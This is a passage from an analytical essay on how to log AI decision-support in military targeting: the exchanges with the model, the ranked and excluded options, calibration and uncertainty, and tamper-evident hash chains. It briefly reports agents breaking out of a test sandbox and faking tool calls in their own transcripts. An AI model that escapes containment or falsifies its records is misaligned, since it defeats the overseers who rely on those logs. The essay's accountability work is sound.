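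There is far less evidence about Rogers's own attention. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and analysts could not extract the data showing what Rogers, the air-warfare officer and one other senior officer did at their consoles. Crist wrote that Rogers had kept watching the gunboats and usually relied on trained operators instead of the text display. The most detailed log of its day covered the junior operators but not Rogers, who turned the firing key. A force that wants to prove that its commanders exercise judgement must log the approver's console at least as fully as the analyst's.

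The frigate's captain, David Carlson, was about 18 miles away and received much of the same data through a link between the ships. He saw a slow, climbing aircraft with no radar emissions and judged that it was no threat, even though the Vincennes had labelled it an F-14. Carlson's position was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for the frigate. Still, he reached a different conclusion from almost the same display, which is good evidence that the information was available to use.

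### What language models change

Investigators could replay the Aegis data because a recorded altitude does not change. Asking a language model the same question again may not reproduce what an officer read. The model usually picks its words partly at random, the supplier may have updated it, and the documents it searches may have changed. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), by two researchers at the software company JFrog, notes that the same request can take a different path on the next run, but does not measure how often this happens.

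The system therefore has to store the exchange itself, meaning the prompt (including any hidden instructions), the documents the model retrieved as they read at the time, the model version, its settings and the full output. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model a user requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also records every search, tool call, human decision and refusal of access. In a military file, a refusal could show that an analyst tried to open a report but lacked the clearance.

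Prompts can also be unusually good evidence of judgement. An analyst who types "When did anyone last confirm that this building holds weapons?" has recorded a doubt in their own words. A request to "summarise the evidence that this is a weapons store" suggests that the analyst had already accepted the label, and it also steers the answer.

Records need to include what the model showed the officer, even when its role is modest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the language model inside Maven helped to coordinate other modules and acted as an interface, but did not directly recommend targets. Yet if an officer reads the model's summary instead of the underlying reports, even an accurate log of those reports would misrepresent what the officer knew.

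Agents, language models that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, may be able to tamper with their own records. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. The reviewers found faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it.

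### Davidovic's argument about agents

Even a complete log might come too late to preserve human judgement. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents that fuse data, combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Such an agent might receive a radar speed of 45 miles an hour and a camera speed of 38, and treat both as describing the same truck. It can choose which sensor to rely on, send a drone for another look and decide whether to consult a person at all. It also uses stored information about past events, so it may raise the threat level in a quiet sector because it resembles one where an ambush took place. An observer who doesn't know about the ambush would not understand why.

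Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it forms a meaningful part of the explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. Much of that explanation lies in the evidence and how it was combined. When an agent combines the evidence, it takes over what Davidovic calls epistemic authority, the right and duty to form the beliefs on which others act. The officer at the end of the process reasons only about what the agent selected. Davidovic concludes that human judgement in that part of the process becomes ineffectual "in almost any sense", and that a final sign-off gives only the appearance of a safeguard.

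Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith. To explain the mistake, people would look at what the police left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

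This supports a narrower conclusion than Davidovic draws. The prosecutor weighed the sighting and the gun but could not weigh an alibi that was missing from the file. Similarly, the only points a commander loses the chance to judge are those that an agent decided and did not disclose.

Human staff have always filtered evidence too. On the Vincennes, Rogers received the wrong altitude through two other people. If relying on filtered evidence rules out judgement, few commanders have ever exercised judgement. Davidovic could reply that a person did the filtering on the Vincennes, and that investigators could question that person under oath. This matters a great deal for responsibility, but it does not prove that a commander can judge a person's summary but not a machine's.

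Davidovic has a stronger answer to another possible objection, that people can supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic replies that agents process too much, too unpredictably, for a human to follow in real time, so another AI would have to supervise them, and it would also be interpreting the evidence. This seems right at the thousand decisions an hour that the US Army has aimed for. It is less convincing for a building that planners have studied for three days, because an analyst then has time to open the main sources and look for conflicts the agent smoothed over. The log of what the analyst opened would then show whether a human had examined the evidence behind the agent's picture.

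Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, but the Pentagon plans in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### Making a log tamper-evident

After a bad strike, someone may want to change the log. Engineers cannot fully prevent this, but they can make a change detectable:

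1. The system gives each entry a time stamp from a clock that all the consoles share, so that investigators can put events from different desks in order.
2. It runs the entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string. Changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.
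3. It copies this hash into the next entry, then hashes that entry as well. Each entry therefore contains the hash of the one before.
4. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the unit, who keeps it.

Suppose entry 41 records that the software dropped the picture of the bakery vans, and an officer deletes that line. The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the copy in entry 42. The officer can correct entry 42, but this changes its hash and breaks the link to entry 43, and so on to the end. A computer could recalculate the whole chain in moments, but the new final hash would not match the outside copy, so that copy is essential. The outside copy also shows if someone has cut off the last entries, which the log alone would not reveal because the remaining entries would still look consistent. Who should hold the copy and who may inspect the log are legal questions.

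*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys existing formats, including one that chains its entries in this way and adds a hash of the system's state at each decision. None of the formats both chains its entries and records everything needed to reconstruct a decision, such as its context and any human override (a person rejecting or changing the system's output).

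A chain preserves whatever was entered into it, including mistakes such as an analyst's wrong date for an image. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about digital signatures, which show who produced a record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that it is true or complete. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that even when a log is unaltered, it may be unclear what legally relevant fact it establishes.

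### The warehouse log

Suppose the warehouse system had logged everything and no one had tampered with the record. The invented extract below shows times in minutes and seconds after the request reached the commander.

| Time | Logged event |
|---|---|
| Before the request | The software finds two images, 14 months and three weeks old, and drops the newer one as a poor match |
| 0:00 | The screen displays the recommendation, the score of 0.87 and three options |
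| 0:14 | The commander opens the older image |
| 0:22 | The commander opens the image details, which include the date |
| 0:25 | The commander closes both |
| 4:40 | The commander opens the estimate of civilian harm |
| 5:30 | The commander approves the strike |

The log shows that the newer picture never reached the screen, so the commander did not ignore the bakery vans. It also shows that the commander had the date of the older picture in view for three seconds, long enough to read it. The log then has a gap of more than four minutes, when the commander may have phoned the analyst and heard that a drone crew had seen rockets there two days earlier, or may have been dealing with another target. A recording of the phone line would help to settle this.

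But a recording of the screen could not show what the commander made of the date. A commander who decided that 14 months was too old, but that the drone sighting made up for it, would make the same clicks as one who read the date, drew no conclusion and moved on.

A log of what someone opened is therefore stronger evidence against judgement than for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of commanders who judge whether a building is still a weapons store open the image details, and that 30 per cent of those who merely approve open them out of habit. Opening the details then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.90 / 0.30), which raises the probability of judgement from 50 to 75 per cent. Leaving them closed has a ratio of one-seventh (0.10 / 0.70), which lowers it from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Typed reasons were stronger evidence for judgement than against it.

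Screen design affects these numbers. If the date is always visible, a commander can read it without clicking, so the log does not show whether he or she noticed it. Hiding the date behind a click gives investigators better evidence but makes a hurried commander more likely to miss it. A force should probably accept the weaker evidence and keep the date in view.

The records in the Vincennes inquiry had the same limit. The tapes prove that the report of a descent was false, but they don't show how much it influenced the decision to fire. Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crowe, who had the same tapes and testimony, thought it unlikely that it alone would have settled the matter. Rogers testified that it was only one piece of information among many.

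## Records of options ranked and excluded

The warehouse log shows that the commander approved one of three options. It does not show the other possibilities, because the software had discarded them before the request arrived. To find out how much of the choice was left to the commander, an investigator needs the option set, meaning every course of action considered, including those the software discarded.

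### How 40 options become three

A program that recommends courses of action generates candidates, filters some out, scores and ranks the rest, and displays a few. The following invented numbers illustrate how the warehouse system might do this.

The system generates 40 candidates by combining the available aircraft, bombs and times of attack, and adds a few ways of finding out more about the building. Nobody programmed it to propose leaving the building alone, so that option is not among the 40.

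Filters then remove 31 candidates. Fifteen need aircraft that are in use elsewhere, and six would hit the building while the school across the road is open. Another six would take longer than the six hours headquarters allows, including a plan to watch the building by drone for a day. The last four are strikes with less than an 80 per cent chance of destroying the building. One uses the smallest bomb, which would do the least damage to the houses nearby.

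The software rates the remaining nine from 0 to 1 on three points and combines the ratings:

score = 0.5 × destruction + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × protection of civilians

The table gives the top four, along with the scores they would have had if the weights had been 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Option | Destruction | Speed | Protection | Score | Score with other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
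| Strike after dark | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Watch by drone for two hours, then decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Get a new satellite picture, then decide | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

These scores only rank the options and are separate from the 0.87 that accompanied the weapons-store label. The screen shows only the three highest-scoring options. The new satellite picture, which might have shown the bakery vans, is left out because its score is 0.02 below the third option's.

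Other people had therefore made much of the decision before the commander's six minutes began, possibly without ever having heard of this warehouse. A programmer left out the option of doing nothing, an officer at headquarters set the six-hour limit, and somebody chose weights that ranked the immediate strike first.

Real planning software has similar steps. An Air Force release republished by MilitarySpot describes a function that determines which actions against a target or other object are "possible, permissible and desirable". The first two words describe filters, and the third describes a score.

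American forces have also long used a numerical threshold for civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the non-combatant casualty value, the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. Above a set figure, the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve the attack. The figure was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Software that can produce hundreds of variants of a strike could easily find one with an estimate of 29. If it scores faster options higher, it will rank that variant highly, because approval from Washington takes time. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on such calculations can displace the judgement of context that the law requires.

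### What the log has to keep

| Step | What to store |
|---|---|
| Generation | All 40 candidates, with the data and software version that produced them |
| Filtering | The rule or threshold that removed each of the 31, its value that day, and who set it, when and on what authority |
| Scoring | Each of the nine options' ratings, the weights, and who chose them |
| Display | The full ranking, where the list was cut, the order on screen, and any option already selected |
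| Human action | Options that the person opened, added, moved or rejected, and any request to see more |

Investigators can use these entries to rerun the ranking, changing one thing at a time. If they raise the time limit to 24 hours, the day-long drone watch is no longer excluded. If they double the weight on protecting civilians and reduce the other two, the strike after dark ranks first. When a small change in a setting reverses the recommendation, the person who chose the setting had a large share in the decision, and the file should name that person.

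The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not require records of the options a system ranked or excluded. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action.

Without such records, it is already hard to establish basic facts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Defense One, however, reported that the model did not directly recommend targets. A log of where each candidate target came from would show which account is right.

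### Order, anchors and defaults

The commander saw the immediate strike first, and what people see first tends to influence them more. One form of this effect is anchoring, in which an early figure or suggestion pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), some participants saw an anchor before the background information and others saw it afterwards. On average, estimates lay 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came afterwards. If the anchor were 100 and the true value 200, typical estimates would be about 151 and 168.

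AI output seems to gain more influence from being seen first than other information does. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with shoppers, who read an AI summary and other customers' reviews of a product. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it before the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence in either order.

Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment, then revised it after seeing the AI's. They gave the AI's advice about half the weight, whether it improved their answer or made it worse, and its influence appeared stronger under time pressure. These experiments did not involve choices between military options, so the size of the effect on a commander is unknown.

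The pathology experiment suggests having the commander note a preferred option before the ranking appears, so that the log shows whether the software changed that preference. This takes time, so it would not suit every target.

A default is an option that takes effect, or stays selected, unless the person changes it. The Patriot's auto-fire mode is an extreme case, because its default is to fire. These three experiments tested order and advice rather than defaults, but a default weakens the record. If the software has already selected the strike, a commander who compares all three options before confirming it leaves the same entry as one who just presses the key. Leaving every option unselected at least forces the person to pick one.

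### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force compared options from people and from AI in three 2025 trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in Las Vegas. Software teams from industry and the Air Force built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and tested the tools in simulated combat.

In the April trial, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI they decided seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The machines made about as many errors as people did. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the staff used AI second.

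The July trial, DASH-2, was about choosing weapons for known targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes tools that gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather.

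Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes per problem, so in practice the ranking determines which ones anybody reads. The release also describes a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. Correcting one design mistake in its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

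In DASH-3, held in September, American, Canadian and British staff and the AI tools drew up whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

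The gap probably overstates the software's advantage in ordinary work. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company with the best tool had reworked them all so that its software could use them. The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools. Henley gives no figure for the others and doesn't explain how many plans the Air Force assessed or who decided that a plan was viable. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

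The published results count workable plans but leave out the most important figures for evidence of judgement: how often operators noticed an unworkable plan, how often they took whichever came first, and whether a better plan had been dropped from the list. The Air Force could collect such figures. At a later DASH, software showed companies and operators measurements of each run as it happened, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

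DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that in May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool built by different companies. One identified objects, another matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the last generated courses of action. If the matching tool excludes a drone, the planning tool cannot propose using it, and its own log would not show why. A complete record therefore has to trace the options from one company's software to the next.

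### What language models propose and leave out

When a language model generates the options, its tendencies affect which ones are included. Researchers have tested commercial models rather than the armed forces' own versions, which have different instructions and data. Investigators can use the results to decide which missing options to look for.

The most likely flaw is an omission. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. They gave the models invented files of ten to twelve documents and checked the resulting briefs against 1,257 items written by experts. The best model got 62 per cent right. Six in ten of the determinations that models failed to make were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved a false or unsupported statement. Models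 scored lowest, at 31 per cent, on listing what the commander still needed to know before deciding. In the warehouse example, that includes whether anyone has checked the building lately. A model whose brief omits that question is unlikely to propose taking a new picture. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so a human staff might leave out just as much.

Models can also answer questions about a rule correctly but fail to identify when it applies. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war and American military rules, and the best answered 95.4 per cent correctly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. The best complied with the law in 92 per cent of the instances where a legal constraint applied, and the worst, a model small enough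 to run on a laptop, in 31 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify the constraint. The two studies used mostly different models, so their results can be compared only roughly.

The list of options a model is given can affect the outcome as much as the choice of model. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, three older models chose from a fixed list of 30 actions. Depending on the model, 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of simulations included at least one attack on a civilian target. But half of the listed actions were strikes, including strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression.

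In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) checked what their menu of options left out. They gave eight models scenarios about nuclear policy and, in a sample, added the choice "None of the above". In arms control, where the only other choices were to cooperate or refuse, the models chose "None of the above" in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Even with a complete menu, models may rarely give some types of answer. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), losing models never offered even a symbolic concession.

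Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a milder option in others. An officer who dislikes the first list could therefore repeat the request until the preferred option ranks first. The log has to keep every run, because the last one alone would make the recommendation look independent of the officer's wishes. It should also keep the order in which the model received the options. When Jensen and colleagues offered two choices on arms control, one model picked the one listed second 65 per cent of the time.

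### Signs that a person weighed the options

Approving the top option is weak evidence that a commander exercised judgement, because good software will often put the best option first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of commanders who exercise judgement choose the top option, as do 97 per cent of those who approve without judging. If the probability of judgement starts at 50 per cent, choosing the top option lowers it to 45 per cent (a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.97, or 0.82), while choosing a lower-ranked option raises it to 87 per cent (0.20 / 0.03, or 6.7).

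A changed ranking is stronger evidence of human judgement when the commander gives a reason specific to the case. If a commander moves a night strike to the top of the list and writes that the street market closes at six, the change is unlikely to be a slip. Without a reason, the change might just reflect a habit of attacking at night.

An option that the commander adds is also good evidence of judgement, since the software did not supply it, provided it responds to something in the situation. For example, a commander might ask for a drone to stay until morning because the imagery is old. An option to use a bigger bomb, however, might come from a commander who had already decided to destroy the building.

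In DASH-3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a starting point to build from. If operators rework drafts in this way, a system that stores the draft alongside the final plan will show what they contributed.

A request to see the excluded options shows that the commander doubted whether three options were enough. Suppose the commander opens the list of 31, finds the day-long drone watch, asks headquarters to waive the six-hour limit and gets permission. The log then contains a question, an answer and a changed decision, which would be hard to explain as mere approval. But if the screen has no way to open the list, an investigator can't infer anything about the commander from the absence of a request.

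The system also needs to record decisions not to act. If it logs only approvals, a commander who studied the warehouse and decided not to strike it looks the same in the records as one who never opened the request. Investigators also can't tell whether someone who approved 50 strikes considered 50 targets or 500.

### Haven't staff officers always done this?

Human staff have always filtered options as well as evidence. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that any good staff officer's job is to prepare information and "package the options for the general", and that the Air Force wants computers to do that work. On this view, the 31 discarded candidates are no more troubling than the plans a human staff drops before a briefing.

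People may not defer to a machine more than to a colleague. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines an earlier experiment in which people gave an answer, received advice labelled as human or AI, and answered again. The advice was the same under both labels, and people moved towards it by similar amounts. The participants were laypeople doing everyday tasks, so the result may not hold for a commander and a trusted chief of staff.

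Software can also offer options that a staff would miss. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that a reconnaissance aircraft came to mind automatically as the way to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

A general can ask a staff officer why the drone watch is missing from the list of options, and the officer can explain or admit to having forgotten it. Different staffs also forget different options. A threshold in a shared system removes the same option from every commander's screen, so comparing lists with a colleague would not reveal the omission.

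Human planners rarely write down each idea they considered and dropped. A program has to hold all 40 candidates in memory to filter and rank them, so saving them takes very little extra effort. An armed force that uses software for this part of staff work can therefore keep a fuller record of rejected options than its staff officers did, if it chooses to store the list.

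## Records of uncertainty and warnings

The software labelled the warehouse a weapons store with a score of 0.87, and the commander's screen showed no other measure of doubt. At best, the score means that about 87 of every 100 pictures given this score in the developers' tests showed weapons stores. If nobody made that comparison, the score measures only how well the picture fits a pattern. Most people would still read it as an 87 per cent chance that the building is a weapons store.

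### What a score leaves out

The score describes the building as it was when photographed 14 months ago. Suppose 0.87 was right on that day, and that 30 per cent of weapons stores move within 14 months (an invented figure). Ignoring the small chance that the building held no weapons then but does now, the probability that it still holds weapons is 0.87 × 0.70, or about 61 per cent, but the screen still shows 0.87.

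A score can also be high in conditions that were absent from the software's training data. A model trained on desert compounds will still score a warehouse in a snowy port, and the score may be no lower even though the setting is unfamiliar.

A system's score sometimes measures something other than what the commander needs to decide. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates the features that make something a lawful target from proxy features, which merely tend to accompany them. Carrying munitions for an armed group makes someone a target, whereas frequently changing phones does not, though software may treat it as a sign of membership. Israel's Lavender system reportedly used signs of this kind to rate most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100, but the accuracy of that report is disputed and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.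 In the warehouse case, the proxy might be lorries arriving at night, which also happens at bakeries.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If a system is well calibrated, labels with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use to test chatbots:

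ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The tester sorts all N answers into groups by stated confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9. In each group, n is the number of answers, accuracy is the share that were right, and confidence is the average stated confidence. An ECE of zero means accuracy and confidence match in every group.

In an invented example, a force checks 200 of its system's labels. In one group of 100, the average confidence is 0.90 and 78 labels are right. In the other, the average confidence is 0.60 and 66 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.09. Across all 200 labels, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.72, a gap of only 0.03, because overconfidence in the first group partly cancels underconfidence in the second. A commander looking at a high score needs the result for the high-confidence group,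 where accuracy is 0.78 and average confidence is 0.90.

A low ECE does not make a system useful. If 5 per cent of the buildings in a region are military, software that gives every building a score of 0.05 has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not distinguish a barracks from a school.

Calibration also requires finding out whether identifications were correct. After a strike, the damage assessment may establish that a building collapsed but not what was in it, and a force has little reason to check buildings it decided not to attack. Unless it checks a sample of both the buildings it struck and those it spared, it can't know how well its scores are calibrated.

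### Overconfident language models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, but their average accuracy was 79 per cent. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones.

In one test, models predicted a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gave the chance that the prediction would fall within a given margin. For a margin of one year, the models' stated chance was 34 per cent, but the chance according to official life tables was about 10 per cent. For a margin of 20 years, the models' figure was 81 per cent and the life-table figure was 92 per cent.

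Models designed to reason at length before answering did far better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5 per cent and their average score 54.2, while the other models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence and scored 52.8. The reasoning models' confidence followed the true odds closely, wherever they learned to produce it. This counts against the sweeping claim in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) that a model's stated confidence is just more text, learned from how people express confidence and not from how often they are right.

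But the lifespan test favoured the models. Their training data may have included the life tables, and the margin in each question showed how hard it was, since a one-year margin is harder to judge than a 20-year one. An old picture of a warehouse, by contrast, doesn't show that the building has since changed hands.

Smaller models, which a unit could run on its own equipment, may be much worse at reporting their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with three to nine billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components. Adjusting these made the models better calibrated, which suggests the problem may be fixable. Until a force has tested its own version, an officer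 has little basis for judging whether to trust the confidence it reports. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, warn that language models put even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, which makes errors hard for an untrained operator to spot.

### When most flags are wrong

Even software with a good detection rate can be wrong about most of the buildings it flags. Suppose a district has 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military. The software flags 90 per cent of the military buildings and 10 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are invented too.)

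| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct. The software wrongly flags a small share of civilian buildings, but there are 19 times as many civilian buildings as military ones. In a district where half the buildings were military, the same software would flag 450 military and 50 civilian buildings, and 90 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer who tested it on an even mix of pictures could truthfully report that figure, but the figure would badly mislead a commander in the first district.

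People use the term "false-positive rate" both for the 10 per cent of civilian buildings that the software flags and for the 68 per cent of flags that are wrong. Wolf defines it in the first sense, then gives examples that fit the second, such as two wrong classifications in every ten proposed targets. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey as saying that only about 90 per cent of the targets identified in Gaza were legitimate. Read literally, this means that about one target in ten was wrong. If 90 per cent were instead the share of real militants that the software found, it would not show how many civilians were on the list. A record that gives an error rate therefore has to state what the rate is a share of.

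A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a drone crew looks at all 140 flagged buildings and makes errors at the same rates as the software. It would confirm about 50, of which 81 per cent would be military. If the crew instead checked the picture the software had used, it would probably repeat many of the software's mistakes.

Wolf recommends giving human reviewers features that the AI has not already used. Lavender's operators reportedly checked one such feature, whether the person was male. That check would catch women whom the software had listed by mistake, but not wrongly listed men.

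### Words, numbers and rival explanations

American intelligence agencies use standard terms to express uncertainty. Their flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to National Intelligence University, and Congress later required them to express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, then issued a standard in 2007. The current scale in ODNI's *ICD 203* has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). A score of 0.87 falls under "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent).

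The standard also separates the likelihood of something from the analyst's confidence in the evidence for it. An analyst could write that the warehouse is very likely a weapons store, but that confidence in this judgement is low because the only picture is 14 months old. ODNI asks analysts to state the causes of uncertainty, including the age of the information, and to identify signs that would change the assessment, but a single score cannot record any of this.

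Analysts don't always follow the standard. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and thinks four bands would be more practical than seven. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that people find words easier and more natural than numbers, and that Canadian analysts feared numbers would mislead.

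Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested how numeric probabilities affect national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky action than those who received them as words, and more open to gathering further information. But when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. Numbers therefore seem to suit commanders who read assessments better than analysts who write them, unless someone checks the analysts' estimates against results.

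Collins and Mandel, in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the reverse. "There is a chance that it holds weapons" and "it is doubtful that it holds weapons" could both describe a probability of 30 per cent, but the first encourages a strike and the second discourages it. An investigator who finds only the word "doubtful" in a file can't tell whether the analyst was estimating the probability or advising against a strike.

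A range, such as 55 to 90 per cent, shows the commander how weak the evidence is, though someone who wants to attack can focus on the upper end. A list of rival explanations, such as that the building is a weapons store, a food depot or empty, gives the commander specific possibilities to check. The experiments on words and numbers do not establish how officers would respond to a range or a list. The list has some indirect support, because Michael and colleagues cite research in which people became less overconfident after considering what information they lacked. The list also makes a better record. If the analyst named a food depot as the main alternative, the log should show whether anyone looked for food deliveries.

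### The duty to verify and to resolve doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf argues that this duty applies at every stage of using decision-support software, because carelessness at one stage could undo careful work at another. It covers deciding which kinds of person or object count as lawful targets, choosing the method and features for recognising them, classifying each person or object, and finding the right target again before the attack. In Wolf's example, staff establish beyond doubt that a factory is military, but then order the attack from so high up that the pilot hits a similar civilian factory instead.

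"Feasible" allows for military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. On Wolf's reading, a force has to weigh these against the civilian lives that a precaution would save. If a slower method would halve the errors, the law may well require it when two in ten proposed targets are wrong, because the gain is large, but may not when only one in a hundred is wrong. Wolf therefore treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution. A force that has never measured it will struggle to show that it weighed civilian lives against military disadvantages.

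Wolf describes a "human plausibility test", in which the operator who approves the target looks at the proposal and asks whether it seems right. The operator can't catch a mistake without seeing at least some of the data behind the proposal, and can't test a 0.87 score on its own.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) adds that verification requires at least reasonably current data, and that under American doctrine targeting officers should review intelligence from all sources, not simply accept a database label. If software reuses an old label, the mistake may reach the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence". A 14-month-old image is hard to defend if a satellite could have taken a new one before the attack, but easier if cloud covered the site and the analyst looked for another source.

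Article 52 requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption and leaves that to the judgement of a reasonable commander. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to lead armed forces to set a numerical threshold, because software needs one. Vestner gives 80 per cent certainty as an example and argues that the threshold could never be lower than 50 per cent, because below that the attacker would be more uncertain than certain.

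Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, had already objected to treating certainty as a single threshold, partly because forces don't choose targets that way. They and Vestner disagree less than it seems, because Vestner accepts that the threshold may vary with the situation, the target and the expected harm to civilians. The bigger difficulty is deciding which figure to compare with the threshold. In the warehouse example, the raw score of 0.87 is above an 80 per cent threshold, but the invented estimate of 61 per cent, which takes the age of the picture into account, is below it. A commander who checks the raw score against the rule has followed a procedure without reducing the doubt.

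### What to record about a warning

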